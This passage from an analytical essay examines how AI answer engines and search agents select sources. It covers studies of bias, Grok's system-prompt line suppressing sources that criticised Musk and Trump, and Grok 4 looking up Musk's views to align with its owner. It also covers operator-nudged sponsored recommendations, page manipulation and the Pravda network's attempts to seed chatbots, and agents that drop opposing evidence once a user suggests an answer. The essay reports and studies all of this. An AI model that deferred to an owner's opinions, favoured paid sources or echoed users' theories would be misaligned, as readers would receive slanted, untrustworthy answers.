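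Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made little difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question, and then stated the question, raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of passages and found that the gain did not come simply from changing the text.

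Those models are now very old, and GPT-4, the most capable model tested, showed no link between a passage's similarity to the question and its win rate. It was therefore reasonable to wonder whether the problem would disappear as models improved.

The preference for sources that contain the query's key terms persisted in a newer test. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested six models, up to GPT-5.2, in 252,000 trials. Each trial gave a model two versions of a product review that differed in one respect, with invented brand names, and recorded which version it cited first. Both orders appeared equally often. In a typical case, GPT-5.2 cited the version with the query's key terms first about 98% of the time (odds of 40 to 1). It cited a version that backed its claims with evidence first only about 68% of the time (odds of about 2 to 1).

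Dates also had a large effect. Nearly every model almost always cited a review dated 2026 ahead of an otherwise identical one dated 2019.

Confident wording also helped in all six models, with odds of nearly 5 to 1 for GPT-5.2. If this carried over to medicine, careful researchers would be at a disadvantage. But the cautious version in the published example says a robot vacuum cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning", which is a much less sensible hedge than those in scientific abstracts. Vishwakarma and colleagues work for the software company Sprinklr and wrote partly for marketers, so they tested what sells a product rather than what makes research trustworthy.

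Keyword matching is also a poor predictor of which sources an engine will cite when all the candidates are already good. Bajemon and Rochet (2026), in *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*, gave ten engines the same five sources for each of 229 questions, though not every engine answered every question. They ranked the sources by how much of each answer cited them. Rankings from a standard keyword-matching formula correlated at only 0.13 with the engines' own, no better than ranking the sources by their position in the prompt. Rankings from rerankers that judge topical relevance, used without further training, correlated at 0.34 to 0.45. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) likewise found that the presence of query words in a document had little to do with models wrongly marking it as relevant.

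These results are compatible. Removing the key terms from a review can leave it with little chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical one, while five pages that all discuss the topic differ mostly in other ways. It seems that a page must cover the right subject to be considered at all, and that its other qualities then determine how much of the answer is based on it.

Bajemon and Rochet also found that each engine's ranking correlated at 0.70 with the average ranking of the others, and at 0.69 after they left out engines from the same company. Yet in the Senate study, most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources. Much of the difference in sources therefore probably arises in the search queries, the index and the ranking, before the model chooses what to cite. Bajemon and Rochet work for a firm that builds tools for predicting citations. None of the ten engines searched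 the web in their test, so this conclusion about live products is an inference.

### Who published it

The left lean that audits find in cited news could come from a preference for certain outlets or for certain articles. To separate the two, Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attributed each story in a pair to a different outlet, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about equally often over many pairs. The researchers did the same with research papers and journals, and with products and online shops.

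Several models consistently favoured some names. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones from the same company, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the same sources highly. None of the twelve models tested was a leading model when the study appeared. The largest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1 Mini, and most of the others were small open models. The link between size and strength of preference suggests that today's leading models have such preferences too, but doesn't prove it.

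Choosing between identical stories is artificial, so Khan and colleagues also used real articles. They took these from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind and picked one. In one version, the articles had no outlet names, and in another they had the correct ones. In three more, the researchers swapped the names between two of the groups, so that, for example, an article from a right-leaning outlet appeared under a left-leaning outlet's name.

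Swapping the publishers' names on articles separates a preference for content from a preference for publishers, because only the second would make a model's choices follow the names. Most models' choices changed noticeably with the names, and right-leaning articles did much better under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. So part of what looks like a preference for left-leaning content is a preference for particular publishers. The smaller models were much less affected.

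In the remaining version, the prompt included an instruction not to favour any news source. This barely changed the results and sometimes increased the share of left-leaning and centrist articles. An instruction did work when Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose between Amazon sellers. When told to focus on price, it picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Telling a model to give weight to something it can see, such as a price, seems to work better than telling it to ignore something it has already read.

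A developer who wants the model to choose articles purely on content could remove the publishers' names before the model sees them. That should work better than instructing the model to ignore the names, but it also discards useful information, such as whether a health page is unsigned or comes from a medical school.

The origin of these preferences is still unclear. Khan and colleagues found that the favoured outlets did not appear more often near the phrase "journalistic standards" in large collections of training text. Fox News appeared near it often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Later training may matter, since two models built from the same base by different methods had markedly different preferences.

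### How often a claim recurs

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented sources and facts so that the politics and history of real publishers would not affect the results. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and organizations that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals or social media users, and asked thirteen open models which detail was correct.

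A model of this kind assigns a probability to each possible answer before it produces one. Schuster and colleagues compared these probabilities with and without the sources:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a civil registry and B to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 0.75. The model's preference for the registry over the user is the difference, 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference for A that doesn't depend on its source. The researchers averaged the result over 7,440 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour whatever comes first or last.

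In the models' combined ranking, governments came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the thirteen models placed governments and newspapers above individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues let the models answer that the question couldn't be settled, most still usually chose one of the two details, and the ranking hardly changed.

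Repeating a claim was enough to reverse the models' preference for the government's table over a social media user's. In one test, the models were given the government's table once and the user's table twice. The second copy was identical and came from the same person, so it added no evidence. Yet the preference moved by 30 points on average towards the social media user, and all thirteen models favoured the repeated claim. A shift of that size would take the 0.75 in the example down to 0.45.

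In two further versions, the preference moved by 34 points when two different users each had their own copy of the table, but by only 6 when a single table named both users as its source. The models were therefore responding almost entirely to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people who supported the claim. They should give more weight to the number of independent supporters, because two witnesses are better evidence than one witness quoted twice.

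Telling the models to assess each source and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining a small model worked better.

People make a similar mistake. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that hearing a statement again makes it seem truer. How much this matters for answer engines depends on how far the result applies outside the experiment. Schuster and colleagues used exact copies, which a search system can detect and remove, and they measured the models' probabilities without letting them reason first. They didn't test the more common case, where ten websites reword one press release. Rewording might weaken the effect, but it would also make the repetition much harder to filter out.

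### What models say and what they choose

Asking a model which sources it favours is simple but not always reliable. Schuster and colleagues asked the same thirteen models which of two sources was more credible, without giving them conflicting tables to judge. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference agreed with the actual one and was stronger. In 38, it was significantly reversed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B rated older people as more credible but favoured younger people when the tables conflicted. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their actual ones.

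Wan and colleagues found a wider gap in their older models, whose ratings of how convincing a passage was, from 1 to 5, had little connection with how often the passage won. Khan and colleagues found that the match between stated and actual rankings varied greatly with the model and the kind of source. So to check its system for source preferences, a company has to observe which sources the model chooses, in conditions close to those of the real product, rather than ask the model.

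Models can also use a bad source even when they can tell that it is bad. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models factual questions about invented subjects, such as the budget of a government agency. In one task, the only document with an answer was unreliable, such as fan fiction, and the prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit that it didn't know. Every model gave the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always, although all of them could correctly state which kinds of source were better.

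The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. So they fail partly because they answer from whatever is available, which is especially dangerous when a search returns nothing good. Reasoning models had a smaller gap between what they stated and what they did, and sometimes none. The best models in that test were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current systems may well do better.

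Yet a newer study of six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, found a similar gap in how models handle statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace conversations in which four sources gave different estimates of a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and sometimes backed its estimate with an impossible statistic. In one case, it reported a margin of error more than fifty times too small for a survey of 2,400 people. They scored the source's influence as follows:

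influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenting source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means that the model ignored the dissenting source, and 1 means that it adopted that source's figure. If the other sources average 82% and the dissenting source gives 49%, an estimate of 60% scores 0.67. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.67 when the dissenting source's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid.

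When Opus reviewed the claim about customers in isolation, it identified the impossible margin every time. In the conversation, it questioned the figure in its reasoning in only 15% of cases, and in about two thirds of those it still endorsed the source. The other models showed the same general pattern, though some of the errors were hard for all of them to find even in isolation.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make, and concluded that it made them more suspicious in general rather than better at discriminating. Their figures look a little more hopeful for the two strongest models, because the checklist lowered their scores less for valid statistics than for impossible ones. Opus's score fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 and 0.04. In two of the other models, the checklist raised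 the influence of the impossible statistics.

### Sound judgement or bias?

Favouring a publisher isn't a fault in itself. Suppose two sources disagree on a yes-or-no question, and on similar questions one has been right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If their mistakes are independent and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that the better source is right are

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6

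which is a probability of about 86%. A model that ignored the publisher would be wasting good evidence. Siding with a civil registry against an anonymous account over someone's date of birth is sensible, and so is much of the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found.

The preference should also depend on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. The difference seems to reflect real knowledge of the journal's strengths.

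Some models also sensibly defer more to a source with a better stated track record. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20% and in 58.6% when it was 90%. Claude did so in 2.6% and 20.3% of cases. GPT rarely followed the source at any stated accuracy, which is harmless if it could already answer the questions correctly. Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend, because it followed the source in about 27% of cases whether the prompt described it as unreliable or excellent.

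A preference is much more suspect when it changes with how the same facts are presented. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% under its X handle. Some models treated a newspaper's age differently when the prompt gave the number of years rather than the founding date. Format can also matter. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 scored 90 out of 100 on questions when written passages and database entries agreed, 68 when the passages were wrong, and 47 when the database entries were wrong. The model apparently gave the short, tidy entries more weight than they deserved.

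Reputation should also count for less when the model can examine the evidence directly. The effect of swapping names on the AllSides articles is therefore more worrying than the preferences between identical stories. The model had only the name to go on when the stories were identical, but the AllSides articles differed and the names still changed the outcome. A fixed preference for official sources would also have misled readers in early 2020 about whether Covid was airborne. Schuster and colleagues warn that no single ranking is right in every context, partly because lobbyists can capture institutions.

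Correctly preferring the more accurate source can still produce a bad selection. If one newspaper is right 90% of the time and another 88%, an engine with room for only one may always cite the first, and readers miss anything the second reported differently.

Political lean is the hardest case because swapping publishers' names shows that the publisher matters, but not whether the model is responding to an outlet's politics or to its reputation for accuracy. A better experiment would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equal accuracy ratings. If the model still favoured one side, reliability could not explain it. But the result would only be as good as the ratings. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images judge news brands, treats one widely used set of ratings as a contested professional standard rather than the truth about any outlet.

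## Who can influence the selection for their own ends?

A model may favour a famous newspaper or a repeated claim without anyone planning it. Other influences on source selection are deliberate, because a citation can bring readers, customers or votes. AI companies write the instructions their systems follow. Publishers decide whether crawlers may access their sites and on what terms, advertisers can pay, and almost anyone can publish a web page.

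### Owners

The best-documented cases of an owner's interests affecting source selection come from xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok. Like other chatbots, Grok has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. In February 2025, users of X noticed that Grok's prompt contained the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

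Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that Grok had temporarily refused to use such sources. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was never involved. *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) also quotes him calling the change "obviously not in line with our values".

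This account may well be true, but it means that one employee could change which sources every Grok user saw without anyone else's approval. The instruction also didn't require Grok to state anything false. Someone who asked who spreads misinformation on X could have received a list of accurate, well-cited examples with two names missing. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because xAI lets users read its prompts. He has a point, but if someone had built the same preference into a reranker, users couldn't have found it by reading the prompts.

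The second incident involved no known instruction. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the model sometimes looked up Musk's stance on an issue before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer to which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of each side's arguments.

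The system prompt, as Grok repeated it to Willison, didn't mention Musk. It told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial. Willison guessed that Grok often checked Musk's views because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. A few days later, xAI gave much the same explanation in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said that the model reasons that it has no opinion as an AI, and then searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

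xAI's explanation fits the evidence, especially the effect of changing "you" to "one". But it leaves open whether Grok's training made Musk's views seem the natural ones to consult, which a system prompt can't show. The remedy may not work either, since telling models not to favour any news outlet barely changed their choices in the experiment with AllSides articles. If xAI is right, an owner's opinions can affect what a model searches for without anyone at the company wanting them to, and a rule against deliberate steering wouldn't cover such cases.

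### Publishers that sign deals or block crawlers

AI companies pay some news publishers for the use of their articles, while other publishers try to keep AI crawlers out.

*Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, suggests that licensing and blocking decisions have large effects on which sources AI tools use. IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the *Guardian*, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. It never used the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies. The *Telegraph* appeared in 4% of ChatGPT's answers and the *Daily Mail* in none. Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, used the BBC for 52.5% of the queries that produced an overview, and Perplexity used it for 36%.

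According to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and respects the BBC's choice to block it. Tobitt (2026) pointed out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity cited the BBC even though the broadcaster blocks its crawlers. The BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action the year before.

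The evidence on blocking is stronger than on payment. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published the same day in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Grok 4 cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet not at all. The researchers point to crawler blocks and licensing as likely reasons.

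Claude still got 90.4% of these questions right, compared with Grok's 95.0%. Without web search, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%, so the chatbots must have found much of the same information elsewhere online. Blocking may therefore reduce the BBC's visibility more than it reduces what readers can learn. Readers may lose more when only one outlet has published an investigation and it blocks chatbots.

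The *Guardian*'s 58% is harder to interpret. The newspaper was also the most common source in Gemini, at 53%, so its deal with OpenAI may not explain its position in ChatGPT. Its website is free to read, which may help it in every AI system.

German data offer a closer comparison, because they come from two versions of one company's product. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, compared over 24,000 answers to news questions, collected over five weeks from ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's programming interface. According to The Decoder, two newspapers from OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, *Welt* and *Bild*, supplied about 13% of the references on the website and 2% of those through the interface. *Welt* was the most-cited source on the website and 61st through the interface.

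OpenAI might favour its partners on the website that the public uses. But public broadcasters also made up a much larger share of sources there, 34.6% against 12.2%, so the website may favour large German outlets in general. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The largest comparison is the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which covers 129.3 million citations from June 2026. It comes from OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell services to marketers. Among news pages that ChatGPT cited at least once, those from OpenAI's partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal. Partners of Google and Perplexity had no such advantage on those companies' platforms.

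Publishers that sign licensing deals are often large, and large publishers might get more citations anyway. The best check in the study uses publishers that signed only with OpenAI. Their pages received 112% more citations than unlicensed pages on ChatGPT and 45% more on the other platforms. If the 45% reflects the publishers' general appeal, they have a further advantage of about 46% on ChatGPT (2.12/1.45 = 1.46). This advantage looks real, though it could come from better technical access to licensed articles rather than a decision to reward partners. Comparing each publisher's citations before and after its deal would be more convincing.

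Whatever causes it, the advantage has little to do with news. Lists of the best products, buying guides, money advice and reviews made up 58.8% of the citations to licensed publishers, while dated news articles made up 5.1%.

### Advertisers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, and had extended them to several other countries by August. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that the company labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. The promise that ads do not influence answers is consistent with the Model Spec, which bars pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal.

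Other companies have similar rules. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (May 2026) reviewed their official documents and found that they commonly label ads and set them apart from the answer. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's response and introduces them with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation. The paper identified no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the text of an answer. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads.

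Ads are already common on questions about shopping. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the marketing company SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (KampaignLab, 2026), from a marketing blog, reports that 88% of advertisers weren't cited in the answer beside their ad.

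That figure is consistent with the companies' promise but doesn't show that they keep it. If the advertisers who make up the other 12% would have made up only 5% without paying, advertising more than doubled their share. A proper test would compare answers to the same questions before and after a company starts buying ads.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a controlled test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%. This suggests that companies should keep ads out of the model's input altogether, since labelling them isn't enough. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT's ads affect its answers, because OpenAI doesn't show ads near health questions and may never give the model the ads' text.

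The business operating a chatbot can also ask it to promote something. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the operator gently nudged them to. The follow-up looked for ways an ordinary user could avoid this. The most effective short request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Asking for a comparison table can help, probably because it puts the price next to the recommendation. But the user has to think of asking, and a table can't include an airline that the operator has removed from the search.

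### Writing pages for answer engines

Outsiders who have no deal with an AI company can still try to influence its answer engine through generative engine optimization, the practice of preparing web pages so that answer engines are more likely to cite them or mention a brand. It grew out of search engine optimization, which aims to raise pages in ordinary search rankings. Much of it is harmless or even useful, such as answering a common question plainly on a page with clear headings. It becomes a problem when it helps a page get chosen over better evidence.

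Companies have a clear commercial incentive to influence which sources AI systems select. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, analysed 34,960 answers to questions that didn't name a brand. GPT mentioned the brand being tracked in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search record, and in 49.0% when it cited the brand's website but hadn't searched for the brand by name. The gap remained large when Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same question. The comparison doesn't prove that the citation caused the mention, since a search that finds a brand's website may also find other pages recommending the brand. Tannenbaum also works for a company in this business.

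It is less clear whether the usual advice works. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that commonly recommended practices were not associated with more citations. The engine's retrieval mattered more. This is compatible with the experiment in which key terms and recent dates strongly affected which product review a model cited, because those reviews had already reached the model, and most pages on the live web never do.

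In Chen and Koudas's data on home internet, 75.0% of citations went to websites that no internet company owned. A company that wants to look good in such answers therefore has more reason to win over reviewers than to improve its own site. In business software, sellers' own websites received 49.3% of citations, so someone asking which product to buy may get an answer in which half the sources come from companies selling one.

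Politics offers similar opportunities. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about the positions of nine Japanese and five American parties. They asked 20 questions per party, in Japanese or English, five times each. They then sorted the cited websites by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. Social networks and personal blogs have a low barrier, news outlets a medium one, and universities and governments a high one. The party's own site and its rivals' sites formed separate groups.

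| Model | Party's own site, Japan | Party's own site, US |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.9% | 28.1% |

Gemini relied most on websites where anyone can publish, which received 19.9% of its citations in Japan and 30.9% in the United States. Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that answers about American politics are at greater risk of manipulation. They also found that the text of answers was closer to party or government pages than to pages on these websites, which should limit the damage.

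The researchers didn't plant anything or check whether anyone else had, so the study measures how exposed the answers are to manipulation, not how often it happens. It also treats a party's own website as the ideal source. This is reasonable for finding out a party's policy and guards against impostors, but parties have an interest in how they look. In Japan's 2026 election, the Communist Party's website was open to crawlers while newspapers were blocking them, which may have helped the party win recommendations. Mochizuki and colleagues accept that organizations may publish only flattering material about themselves, and propose setting target shares for different kinds of source in each subject area.

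### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites, in dozens of languages, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels. The French agency Viginum, which tracks foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. The sites publish millions of articles but attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are aimed mainly at AI systems.

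The ratings company NewsGuard supported this view in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues disagreed later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their smaller audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of those references came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had written little about. The researchers argued that the chatbots referred to the network because reliable sources were scarce, and that there was little evidence it had succeeded in manipulating them.

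The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was already promoting, which is a good way to find failures but doesn't reliably show how often ordinary users encounter them. NewsGuard also benefits from an alarming result, because it sells data that AI companies can use to filter out such sites. However, a small audit could easily miss a problem that affects only certain subjects or languages.

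The German study of ChatGPT found that asking for a wide range of sources also led it to cite more partisan and propaganda sites, including news-pravda.com, according to The Decoder. Reliable outlets covered these subjects, so a gap in coverage can't be the whole explanation. The request itself pushed ChatGPT towards unusual sources, and it apparently didn't distinguish between a different perspective and an unreliable one.

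A more recent paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), describes posting articles about invented topics on a public website and then asking ten AI search tools about them. Several tools cited the posts, but ChatGPT and Qwen never did in the part of the experiment that varied the number of articles. Posting more articles increased total citations, but far less than proportionally. Because nobody else had written about the topics, the experiment doesn't show that posting many pages could displace good reporting, though models' tendency to favour repeated claims is some reason to worry that it might.

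The gap explanation is better supported so far, but it is only partly reassuring. A propagandist who invents a story is the first to write about it, and so can create a gap and fill it at the same time. It would help to settle the dispute if researchers compared answers about a false claim before and after reputable outlets debunk it. If the network's pages merely fill gaps, they should mostly disappear from the answers once better pages exist.

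### What the law requires

Much of the law on search rankings is older than answer engines, so whether it covers them depends on how broadly legislators defined search. The EU's 2019 regulation on fairness for business users of online platforms requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine their rankings and the relative importance of each. If businesses can pay to improve their position, the search engine must explain how. It need not reveal its algorithms. The regulation defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format", which should include Google's AI Overviews and very probably an answer engine such as Perplexity. It is less clear whether the definition covers a chatbot that only sometimes searches. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so these duties may not last.

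Under EU consumer law, search results shown to consumers must clearly disclose advertisements and payments to rank products higher. British law has an equivalent rule. Neither requires the results to be a list of links, so both plausibly cover a paid product recommendation in an AI answer. They don't cover a political party or a newspaper that isn't selling the reader a product.

Two other EU laws apply to the largest companies. The Digital Markets Act bars Google from favouring its own services in search rankings and requires fair, transparent conditions for ranking. Its definition of ranking applies even if the user sees only one result, so it fits AI answers well. The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks, such as those to elections, including risks from their algorithms. They must also keep a public archive of their ads. Google Search and Bing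 have had these duties since 2023, and AI answers built into them are part of the service. For ChatGPT's search, the duties begin only after the Commission formally designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature in 2025, far above the 45 million threshold for designation.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which allows the CMA to set rules for the company. The designation includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in those two AI features, and to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. These rules would apply only to Google, so they wouldn't cover ChatGPT or Claude.

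US federal law has no general requirement that search engines disclose how they rank unpaid results. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and in 2013 its staff told search companies that they must keep ads distinguishable from other results, whatever form search takes. That principle extends naturally to ads in AI answers.

The rules on payment all cover cases where a business that wants attention pays the company that ranks it, but in a news licensing deal, the AI company pays the publisher. If ChatGPT favours OpenAI's partners, the bans on hidden paid placement probably don't apply, and a reader in London or Berlin has no clear right to know which of the cited newspapers OpenAI pays.

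## Do AI research agents look for evidence against their conclusions?

A research agent can end up with a one-sided set of sources even if no owner, publisher or advertiser interferes. Each search it writes contains a guess about what the answer will look like. If the agent forms a view early, that view can shape what it searches for next, which results it opens and when it decides it has read enough.

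### The wording of a search

A retriever finds pages that resemble the query in wording or meaning. The query "evidence that magnesium improves sleep" closely resembles a page arguing that magnesium works, but is less similar to one titled "Magnesium no better than placebo for insomnia". The query "does magnesium improve sleep" should match both pages about equally well. An agent may write the first query simply by turning the user's request into keywords, without having reached a conclusion about magnesium.

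*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) cites work by Chen and Choi (2024) in which retrieval systems tended to return information that matched the query's perspective.

People write slanted queries too. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, using Google, ChatGPT and tools they had built. Participants' existing beliefs influenced their search terms, and the narrow results limited how much they changed their minds. They changed their minds more when the researchers altered the software to return broader results.

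A search based on a neutral question may still miss many studies that found no effect, because researchers often describe such results with phrases such as "no significant difference" or "failed to replicate". Finding these studies can take a separate search. Models differ in how they handle this, as their searches in the Senate-race study showed.

### The decision to stop

Deciding when to stop reading is also part of source selection. Suppose an agent reads the ten studies from the earlier example, four positive and six negative, one at a time in random order. The agent stops and reports a benefit as soon as it has read two more positive studies than negative ones, and otherwise reads all ten.

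This agent stops early 21% of the time. When it does, a reader who assumed the studies it had read were a fair sample would put the probability that the treatment works at 0.84, whereas all ten studies would have given 0.16. Now suppose the query's wording slants the search fairly mildly, making each remaining positive study twice as likely to come up next as each remaining negative one. With the same fairly ordinary stopping rule, the agent then stops early and reaches the wrong conclusion 48% of the time.

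Systematic reviewers, who try to collect every study on a medical question, guard against both problems. Before searching, they write down their search terms and their criteria for including studies, and they then screen every study the searches return, whatever its findings. An agent that decides after each round whether to continue searching lacks these protections unless its developer or user adds them.

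### When the user already has a theory

The most direct test of these effects in search agents is Xiao and Yu's *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). It used 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents and a question with a known answer. Ten models could run keyword searches and open documents. Because the facts were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory.

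In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. Xiao and Yu tested each model with and without the suggestion, allowing eight searches or document openings per question. They recorded whether any document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results, and whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when the user made the suggestion.

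| Model | Found opposing evidence | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −41.0 | −42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.5 | −21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | −21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

A user's stated opinion can greatly change which sources an agent retrieves, but the effect depends on the model. The documents and the search tool stayed the same, so the two GPT models must have written different queries or searched less. GLM-5, MiniMax and Haiku found the opposing evidence about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so the problem was in what they opened or how they used it. These results exclude the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

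An agent can reasonably check a user's theory first, since users often know something about their subject. The GPT models' fault was that they often failed to find any evidence against the theory. I would be careful about assuming the effect is as large on the web, where almost any search may turn up an opposing page by accident. These documents also had a median length of about 18 words, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

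The order of the results also mattered. In a second experiment, the first page of results always held the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. Moving the document that supported the wrong answer to the top made Opus 5 adopt that answer 26 points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models. The search experiment allowed only three actions, so it resembles a very short search.

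Opus 5's errors seem to have come from reading too little. When the wrong document ranked first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 trials and gave no wrong answers in those trials. In the other 142 trials, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the right document, so reading more would have helped it much less.

A third experiment gave the agents a record of ten earlier steps down a dead end. Compared with an equally long neutral record, this made Opus 5 15 points less likely to switch to a productive line of search, and Qwen3-Next 63.5 points less likely. It made no detectable difference whether the record described the wasted work as the agent's own or someone else's, which is evidence against anything like pride as the cause. The agents seem to have continued the line of search that was already in their context.

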